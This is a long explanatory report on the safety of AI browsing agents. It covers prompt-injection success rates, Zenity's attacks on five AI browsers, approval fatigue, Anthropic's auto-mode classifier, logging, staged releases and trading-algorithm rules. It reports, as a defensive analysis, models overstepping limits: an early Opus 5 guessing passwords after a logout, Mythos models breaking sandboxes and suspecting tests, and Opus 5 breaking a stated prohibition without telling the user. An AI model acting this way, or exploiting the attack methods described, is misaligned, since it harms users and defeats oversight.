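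Anthropic gives a different number on its help pages, where it tells users that its current configuration reduces attack success "to less than 0.08%". That figure is for Opus 4.8, not the models in the August results, and it seems to count single attempts. The system card lists one success for Opus 4.8 with all safeguards on, and one success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%. The help page figure probably comes from that result, although the page describes a test that combines known techniques, which sounds more like the November one. Either way, 0.08% is the chance that one attempt from Anthropic's collection works on one model, not the chance that a user suffers an attack over a year.

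### From one attack to many

To get from a rate per attack to a risk over time, suppose an agent obeys a fraction *p* of the hostile pages it meets. It resists one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the encounters are independent, it resists *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.3%, the rate for Fable 5, and *n* is 100, the agent resists every attack with probability 0.997^100, or about 0.74, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 26%. The table applies the formula to several of Anthropic's figures.

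| Success rate per attack | 10 hostile encounters | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (Opus 4.8, help page) | 1% | 8% | 55% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5, all safeguards) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1.4% (Opus 4.5, November 2025 test) | 13% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| 3.8% (Opus 5, no added safeguards) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

These figures count attacks the agent encounters, not web pages it visits. One user might take years to encounter 100 attacks, but the total across all the company's users grows much faster. If a million users each encounter one attack, a 0.3% success rate means about 3,000 successful attacks.

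### What a zero means

Zero successes in testing doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and a tester runs *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value where that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. Thirty trials with no successes are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300.

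The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the finding that no attack worked in any of the 129 environments. Even if the environments were a fair sample, the rule of three (3/129) means that up to about 2.3% of similar ones might fall to an attacker with ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the limit to about 0.23% per attempt, but that is too optimistic because ten attempts on the same page have a lot in common. Even at 0.23%, there would be a 21% chance of at least one success over 100 encounters.

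This is still a very good result, and much better than anything from 2025. It supports saying that the known attacks now rarely work on Claude in Anthropic's own products, which is a much smaller claim than saying that prompt injection is solved.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that encounters are independent and equally dangerous, and the 3/*n* rule assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. An attacker can violate these assumptions.

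The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which one strong attack got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6%, and 100 attempts in 63%. If each attempt were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some targets resist every attack while others fail quickly.

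The same dependence can also help an attacker. Someone who finds wording that works can put it on thousands of pages, and every user of the same agent then faces an attack that may succeed close to 100% of the time instead of 0.3%. In the Comet audit, a fake system message worked only when it contained spelling mistakes. The average success rate across many attacks is a poor estimate of the rate for the one an attacker will choose to reuse.

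Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic acknowledges that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It says its own tests favour the attacker, who gets many attempts and can tune the attack to the exact test scenario. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That argument is reasonable for a custom agent inside a company, but weaker for a browser extension that anyone can buy, since an attacker can practise on their own copy until an attack works and then publish it.

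### Zenity's findings on five products

Outside researchers have kept finding attacks that work. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, the security company Zenity showed what it had done with five AI browsing products. SC Media (2026) reports that the researchers put their instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, with these results:

| Product | What the researchers made the agent do |
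|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Take over a whole PC in about five seconds, and steal every password in a 1Password account and change its master password |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Make a user's private GitHub code public, and trick Amazon's shopping assistant into replacing a cheap order with an Xbox |
| Claude's browser extension | Send phishing emails, add files to the user's Google Drive, and log in to accounts by waiting for emailed one-time codes |
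| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | Open a malicious site that ran malware in the background |
| Google Chrome with Gemini | Delete rented servers on Amazon Web Services |

A hostile website could also fill the browsing history of all five products with pages the user had never chosen to open, which matters because the agents can summarise that history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found earlier in the year that four of the products could read across the boundary between sites.

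Chrome performed best. The researchers couldn't get Gemini to access local files, and it opened a malicious address only after they split the address into pieces for it to reassemble. Google was also the only company to fix everything Zenity reported, and it paid a $1,000 reward. The other companies told Zenity that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had already seen them or did not think them worth fixing, though Perplexity did fix the flaw that allowed the PC takeover.

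Zenity sells security for AI agents, and conference talks favour dramatic cases. The SC Media report gives no model versions or success rates, so readers can't tell how often these attacks work, or whether the Claude attacks would have got past the safeguards Anthropic tested that summer. The report can still be reconciled with the zero success rates in Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Zenity looked for any attack that would work. A developer needs both kinds of test, and a small team can do some of the second kind by asking a colleague who didn't build the agent to spend a day attacking it.

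### Benchmarks from outside the companies

An independent benchmark lets people compare products on the same attacks. For recent models, the closest to this is a test that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI companies. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer's graphical interface, so its results apply only indirectly to browsing agents. Participants in a competition searched for attacks, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked across several models.

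Anthropic ran the benchmark itself for the Opus 5 system card. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark, the best model from another company | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The gap is large, and Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public versions may have had some. But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and all of these models now have successors.

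Academic benchmarks test browsing agents more directly but use older models. The WebTrap Park benchmark, from Fudan University, has 1,226 tasks that include planted instructions, harmful requests from users, and deceptive websites that use fake urgency or rewards. It tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now long out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to current agents. The choice of program that controls the browser probably still affects how well an agent resists attacks. With GPT-4o in every case, the average share of attacks resisted ranged from 62% to 77% depending on which open-source program was used. Wu and colleagues also found that, within Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 67% of injections when it could see the page as an image and 52% when it received only text.

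Settings within a single product can matter just as much. In a browser, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts when it reasoned at length before acting, compared with 17.8% when it did not. In coding tasks the effect was reversed, with rates of 7.0% and 17.4% respectively. A model's published hijacking rate is therefore a rough guide at best. Developers need to test the whole agent as they intend to ship it, and test again whenever they change the model, its settings or the program around it.

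### Tests for plain mistakes

Many failures involve no attacker, so an injection test won't catch them. These tests keep the task and the scoring rule but replace the planted instruction with a situation that invites a mistake. The October incidents and Anthropic's own monitoring suggest several:

- **A form with no confirmation page.** The tester asks the agent to fill in a form and stop before sending it, but the first button sends it. Claude Haiku 4.5 made this mistake on a real government form. The agent fails if the practice server receives anything.
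- **A product that no shop sells.** The right answer is that it isn't available. The agent fails if it substitutes a different product without saying so, or leaves the permitted sites to look for one.
- **A login that expires halfway through.** The agent should stop and tell the user. An early version of Opus 5, logged out by accident during an evaluation, started guessing common passwords and then found another way in.
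- **Two contacts with the same first name.** The agent fails if it picks one and sends the message without asking.

Anthropic tests its own models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox. The model can solve most of them only by breaking out, so the correct response is usually to give up. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this improvement may be because Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested, as it is one of the two models that did so most often.

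Explicit prohibitions need their own tests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 and about as often as Opus 4.8, even though it was less reckless overall. In one case, Opus 5 was instructed not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. Its reasoning mentioned the rule and then justified breaking it, and it fetched the page without telling the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A tester who runs a few dozen ordinary tasks would almost certainly miss behaviour this rare, so the test scenarios have to include tasks that the prohibition makes harder to complete.

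These calculations are more reliable for mistakes than for attacks, because mistakes, unlike attackers, don't adapt, and the developer knows how many tasks the agent performs. If an agent wrongly submits 0.5% of forms, the chance of at least one wrong submission in 200 forms is about 63%. Three hundred test runs without an error would suggest a true rate below about 1%, as long as the practice forms resemble the real ones. Testers should count errors from the server's log of submissions, because an agent may not report breaking a rule.

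## Approval, monitoring and staged release

Some attacks and mistakes will get through however well an agent does in tests, so developers also need controls that work while it runs. A person or a program can approve actions before they happen, limits can end a run that goes wrong, and logs can show what the agent did. Anthropic and OpenAI also released their browsing agents in stages, allowing more at each stage.

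### Which actions need approval

OpenAI let its Operator agent do some things alone, required it to ask the user before others, and trained it to refuse a few. If a user wanted shoes, Operator could search the shops and go to the checkout, but it had to ask before paying. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. The tasks it was trained to refuse included stock trades and bank transactions. On email sites, where a mistake could expose private messages, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

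In this design, the model decided when to ask for approval. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that these requests reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, asked in 91% of such cases overall, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The rate was between 99.9% and 100% for payments, high-stakes messages and changes to who can open a document.

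A model can still fail to stop after receiving the fact that should stop it. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where one page held a fact that made the requested action harmful. In the DeepSeek runs where the agent had to pass through that page, it always received the page before deciding, yet it confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of those runs.

It is safer for the program around the model to decide which actions need approval. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the model fills in a form to create a visitor badge for Mira. The program checks each action beforehand and allows only typing "Mira" in the name field or clicking the button that creates the badge. The developer has in effect approved those two actions in advance. This works well for a narrow task like the price prototype, whose program can refuse every form submission. An agent that writes email needs a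 person's approval, because nobody can list the right messages beforehand, but the program can still stop before every "send" and show that person the recipient and the text.

### Batches of actions and pages that change

Suppose an agent on a shop's enquiry page requests three actions at once: click on the message box, type a message, and press Enter. If the program asks for approval only at the start, the user sees a harmless-looking click on a text box, and the message goes out without further approval. The program therefore has to check each action just before running it.

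Anthropic also tells developers to run each batch of actions in order and stop at the first failure. If a click misses, the text typed next could end up in another field. After stopping, the program reports to the model which actions did not run, and the model plans again. Developers who find this hard to manage can turn off batching and receive one action at a time, which makes the agent slower.

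An approved click can still land on the wrong thing if the page changes in the meantime. In OpenAI's parcel exercise, the program checks the click's position when the model requests it and again just before clicking, and refuses to click if the button has moved.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this delay, which security engineers call the gap between "time of check" and "time of use", in *Atomicity for Agents*. A model may take several seconds to choose an action while the page keeps running. On the Forbes homepage, an advert that loads late can cover part of the area where the agent was about to click. The researchers tested 10 open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered a button, and others let a one-time login code expire. Others changed a price, raising a ticket from $500 to $700 while an agent with a $600 limit was deciding.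 All 10 agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change.

Agents that clicked by screen position failed when the layout moved. Agents that selected a button by its identifier in the page's code often did better, because the click either followed the button or failed. Neither method helped with the ticket, because only the price had changed and the "buy" button had not moved.

Asking a person for approval lengthens the delay, perhaps by minutes if the user is away from the screen. The approval should therefore cover a particular button, recipient and amount, and the program should compare all of them with the page immediately before it acts. Jiang and colleagues propose a broader check, which watches the page's content and layout while the model plans, and cancels the action and alerts the user if either changes. That reduces the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. But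 the check can't look inside frames from other sites, and rotating adverts or a live stock counter might set it off constantly. For a small team, checking only the approved details is probably more practical.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them. The best figures come from Claude Code, which asks before it runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

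Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

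OpenAI's estimate for Operator presumably depends on users reading the question. If Operator asked 92% of the time and its users noticed only 13.6% of the mistakes, approval would stop about one mistake in eight. That comparison is crude, because "Should I send this email?" is easier to judge than a line of code. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the automated alternative.

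*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

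More approval requests can make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it agrees with the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment.

Supervision can work when people have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the live page, and eight said they switched back and forth, often missing actions. A good approval request would therefore be rare. It would also describe the action's effect, such as "Send this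 message to sam@example.com. You can't undo this," because users learn almost nothing from being asked to approve "left click at 640, 512".

### How automatic approval works

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a classifier to approve actions in place of the user. It appeared as a preview in Claude Code in March 2026 and became generally available there in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism, and in late October Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers and teams. In Claude Code it works as follows:

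1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's own project.
2. A fast classifier gives every other action a yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If it says no, the classifier looks again and reasons about the action before deciding.
4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without getting around the block.
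5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the pages and files the agent has read or the agent's explanations of what it is doing. Neither a hostile page nor those explanations can therefore influence the classifier directly. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest kettle, and a planted review causes the agent to type a password-reset code into a shop's enquiry form. The classifier blocks the action because finding the cheapest kettle doesn't require sending a code to a shop.

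Under this design, the classifier can't check facts that appear only on the page. If a user asks the agent to reply to Sam and it picks the wrong Sam, the action still appears to match the request. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in coding, where the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

Browser actions are harder to check because a coding command usually shows what it will do, but a click at a point on the screen doesn't. This is why ceLLMate checks web requests instead. The program could give the classifier the button's label, but the page's owner writes that label and might be the attacker. Anthropic's examples for Chrome are opening a new site and typing text, both easy to compare with the user's request. Its announcement doesn't explain how the classifier judges a click.

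### People or classifiers

The experiment with the paid testers is the strongest evidence for classifiers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

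Classifiers can fail to stop less obvious dangers. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the company's employees wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier let 17% of them through. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake, which is low enough that most users would hardly notice.

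The classifier may have improved since then. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But every user has the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a gap can use it against all of them, whereas people make different mistakes. Returning a blocked action to the agent and asking it to try something else is also risky, because Claude's wrong actions on public websites often began with an obstacle that it worked around.

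Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

In the experiment, a classifier and a tester together would have caught 943 of the dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This suggests that having people review everything adds very little protection against obvious dangers. People are useful where the classifier lacks the facts, such as which Sam the user meant or whether the price is acceptable. A browsing agent should therefore have a classifier check routine actions, and should also ask the user before buying, sending or deleting anything.

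### Limits, cancellation and monitoring

Both companies' sample programs limit how many times the model can reply, mainly to prevent an endless and expensive loop. Anthropic's stops after 10 rounds, and OpenAI's stops after 20 and tells the developer to inspect the last result. A loop can start as in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, where a login code expires while the agent is thinking, the site issues another, and that one expires too. On a real account, the repeated failures could lock the user out.

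Limiting an agent's steps does little to limit damage, because one click can place an order and one script can perform many actions. Developers should therefore also limit the agent's running time, spending and form submissions, and the program should enforce each limit itself.

A rented browser can keep running after the developer's program crashes. OpenAI advises setting a session timeout, closing the session even if the run fails, and checking the provider's dashboard if the cleanup fails.

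Users also need a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's booking demo lets a person watch the browser, take control, give it back or stop the run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them and no documented way to do so for four. Users of Perplexity's Comet and the Browser Use agent could not easily intervene once a task had begun. A stop button can't undo a message the agent has already sent, so it is most useful when the program also pauses before each consequential action.

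A monitor can stop the run without waiting for the user to notice a problem. Operator's monitor checked each screen and paused the agent at any suspected prompt injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts from OpenAI's red-teaming and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. After one testing session, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

That false alarm rate is about one screen in 300, so a task with 30 screens would have roughly a 10% chance of a needless pause. Real attacks are also much rarer than they were in OpenAI's test. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, users would see about 34 false alarms for every real alarm. They might well learn to dismiss the warnings, as they do with approval requests.

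### What a log needs to contain

Anthropic took more than two months to find the false murder tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police. A developer can find such an action much sooner, and tell the people it affected, if the log records the following for each step:

- the time and an identifier for the run
- the user's request, and the versions of the model and the program
- the page's address before and after the action
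- the action itself, with the button's label and any text the agent typed
- the web request that left the browser and the site's reply, including any reference number
- who or what approved the action, and the information they had when they approved it

Logging the web request matters because the record of a click may not show that a form was submitted. The recipient needs the submitted text, the time and the reference number to find and delete the entry. The record of approval helps the developer fix the cause, since the fix depends on whether a person approved a misleading request or a classifier misjudged the user's consent.

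The log should also list form submissions separately, so that nobody has to search through thousands of page views to find them. For the price prototype, that list should always be empty, and any entry should trigger an alert the same day. The program or the network proxy should write the list, not the model.

To notify people quickly, the developer can store a contact address beside each site on the allowlist. The notice should state what the agent sent and when, whether it sent anything else, and how to recognise the agent. ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, so a site that checks the signatures can find all of the agent's visits in its own logs.

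Detailed logs can leak private data. The program should mask passwords and card numbers before saving anything, limit who can read the submitted text, and delete it after a set period. Many products fall well short of this standard. Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of actions, and that 12 offered no usage monitoring beyond a notice when the user reached a limit.

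### Claude in Chrome, August 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic began its staged release in August 2025 with 1,000 Max plan subscribers chosen from a waiting list. It asked for people whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Claude could read and act in users' own browsers with their logins, but users controlled which sites it could open, and it asked for confirmation before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. An experimental autonomous mode asked less often. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites. It cited its attack tests as evidence, in which safeguards had halved the attacks' success rate to 11.2%, and said it wanted to get much closer to zero before a wider release.

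In November 2025 Anthropic opened its browser extension to every Max subscriber as a beta. It said its progress against prompt injection had informed the decision, and reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against its best model with improved safeguards. It also said that no browser agent was immune to such attacks.

The extension became generally available on all paid plans in August 2026, with automatic approval for actions that a classifier labels safe. Users can switch automatic approval off, and administrators of business accounts can limit the extension to approved sites. Some earlier restrictions were also relaxed. Claude can now ask for permission to open financial sites, which were previously blocked. In the new attack tests, no attacks succeeded against most current models, and 0.3% succeeded against one.

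Anthropic widened access as its results improved, and it was unusually open about its figures. But almost all of its evidence concerns prompt injection. The November and August announcements give no figures for ordinary mistakes, such as messages sent to the wrong person, although a pilot with real users is a good way to collect them. The attack tests also did not cover flaws in the extension's code, and LayerX had shown in April that another extension could give Claude instructions. The experiment that supported automatic approval used coding commands, so it is only indirect evidence about web pages.

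### OpenAI's agents, January 2025 to August 2026

OpenAI's releases differ more from one another, because each was a new product.

| Release | What it newly allowed | Evidence OpenAI offered |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | A limited group of users could send an agent to websites in a remote browser | It asked for approval in 92% of the cases that needed it. It fell for 23% of 31 injection scenarios, against 62% without safeguards |
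| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | More users, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive | It asked for approval in 91% of cases, and almost always for the most serious actions. It ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, and resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data |
| Atlas, October 2025 | The agent could work in the user's own browser, with their logins and browsing history | "Thousands of hours" of red-teaming, with no success rates in the announcement |
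| ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension, which replaced Atlas in August 2026 | Several tabs, downloads and account logins, where available | No test results in the notice announcing the change |

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3 and kept the same safeguards. ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3-based Operator on several tests. It resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak data, compared with 75%, and refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98%. The tests covered only the model, not the other protections. OpenAI also limited the risk by switching off ChatGPT's memory, restricting the terminal's internet access, and requiring users to watch when the agent was in an email or bank account. Removing some access while adding more was a good idea, but a drop in scores like this would give a developer a strong reason to delay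 the release.

Atlas moved the agent from a remote browser into the one where the user was already logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) explains that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs, and that it paused on some sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode. In a statement that Willison quoted, OpenAI's head of security called the logged-in mode "most appropriate for well-scoped actions on very trusted sites".

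Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker that searched for weaknesses in the released product. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks it found. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company also said such attacks may never be fully solved. According to ITPro, OpenAI advised people to stay logged out where possible and to review every confirmation request carefully, though the evidence on fatigue suggests that such careful review is hard to sustain.

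Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, about a month after OpenAI announced its retirement. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* presents this as a move to better products, not a response to a safety problem. The newer products may allow downloads, which Atlas's agent could not make at launch. Retiring a browser also creates risks, because it becomes easier to attack once security updates stop, and cookies exported from it can still open users' accounts.

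### What other developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about the safety of their agents than most developers do. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or virtual machines for only 9 of the 30 agents in their index. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

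These figures cover only what developers had made public. The researchers didn't test the products. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies replied with substantive comments. The index is also a year old. A company may use a sandbox without mentioning it, but a buyer can't rely on undisclosed protections.

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, told companies in December 2025 to block AI browsers for the time being. That advice was reasonable then, because Atlas was two months old, Claude in Chrome was a beta, and both makers said prompt injection remained a serious risk. Test results have since improved a great deal, and administrators can now restrict Claude to approved sites, so a total ban is harder to justify for a company that can manage those settings. But the attacks Zenity demonstrated in August 2026 worked on current products from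 five makers. A company could sensibly block these browsers by default and allow a small group to use one on a short list of sites.

### Conditions for moving to logged-in accounts

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a threshold that its agent had to meet before the next stage. A developer with a prototype on public sites can set one in advance, when there is less pressure to release. The two histories and the research on approval suggest these conditions:

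1. The agent has completed at least 300 runs on public sites and in dummy accounts, and the server logs show no submission that nobody approved.
2. The program decides which actions need a person's approval. It shows the recipient, content and amount, and checks them again immediately before acting.
3. Reviewers still notice bad requests. The developer can copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved. If reviewers approve it, they are probably receiving too many requests.
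4. The team can find a harmful action within a day. To check this, a colleague makes the agent submit a form on the team's own server without telling the others, and times how long they take to notice and write to the "victim".
5. A new version does at least as well as the old one on every safety test before it receives the same access. ChatGPT agent would have failed this condition.
6. The first real account holds little of value, and the developer can end its sessions and change its password within minutes.

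For the price prototype, the first account would be the separate mailbox that holds only forwarded receipts, with read-only access. After a few weeks without problems, the developer might add one permission, such as moving messages to a folder, and run the tests again. Each step should have a written condition for reversing it, such as a single message sent to the wrong person. Even large companies sometimes have to reverse a stage, as Anthropic did when it suspended internet access for its own evaluations after the October disclosures.

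## Release rules for trading algorithms and payment services

The conditions for moving a browsing agent into a real account are only advice, but regulators set binding rules for older kinds of automated software. Software has bought shares and moved money for people for many years, and the investment firms and payment companies that use it must test it, limit it and be able to stop it.

### EU rules for trading algorithms

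A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell an investment, such as its timing, price or size. In the EU, firms that use one must follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

The firm first tests the algorithm in an environment separate from its live trading systems. It can build this environment itself or use one from an exchange or a software supplier, but it stays responsible for the tests. It has to make sure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off. A person at the firm whom senior management has designated then authorises the release.

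Before the algorithm starts trading, the firm sets limits on how many investments it can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of exchanges it can use. The Commission wants cautious limits and closer monitoring than usual, even for an algorithm that already works well on another exchange. By the same reasoning, adding a fifth shop to the price prototype would count as a new deployment.

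Other controls apply while the algorithm runs. Automatic checks block any order with an unusual price, value or size. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system disables it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The trader in charge and a risk team that doesn't report to the trader both monitor the trading live. Alerts have to appear within five seconds, whereas Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip.

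The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange, though it can't reverse completed trades. To cancel orders selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each one.

After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets supervisor, worked with national regulators to review how firms check their orders. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had the checks, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". The briefing isn't binding, but it sets out what supervisors expect of firms, and several of its points apply to browsing agents.

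ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader can't override a hard block, even by splitting a large order into smaller ones. ceLLMate can prevent an agent from splitting orders this way by counting them. A soft block only warns the trader, who can continue, preferably after entering the order's details again. Re-entering details might reduce approval fatigue, since it is hard to do without reading them, but it would frustrate users if an agent asked many times a day.

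A program that sets any detail of an order counts as a trading algorithm even if a person authorises every order before it goes out, so adding a confirmation button doesn't exempt a firm from testing. ESMA suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component or changes a supplier or data feed, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. Developers of browsing agents face the same problem whenever they switch to a new model version.

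### The US market access rule

Some US brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, with no checks. Traders called this "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place $720 million of orders.

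Under the rule, a broker must check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that exceeds preset credit or capital limits or appears to be a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, although it can reasonably allocate some of them to another registered broker. It cannot rely on a customer's promise to run its own checks. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

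The advice to keep a browsing agent's limits outside the model's control follows the same principle. The SEC also put the duty on the firm that holds the connection to the exchange. The nearest equivalent for a browsing agent is the developer whose program controls the browser.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million. The SEC describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

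The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for it because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors' orders that day. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

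Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customer wanted.

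In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute. The fault also affected other investors: in 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

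Several ordinary checks could have prevented the loss or reduced it:

- **A second look at the installation.** Knight had no written procedure requiring one.
- **A comparison of orders in and out.** Nothing checked whether the program was sending out more than customers had ordered.
- **A limit that stopped trading.** The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.
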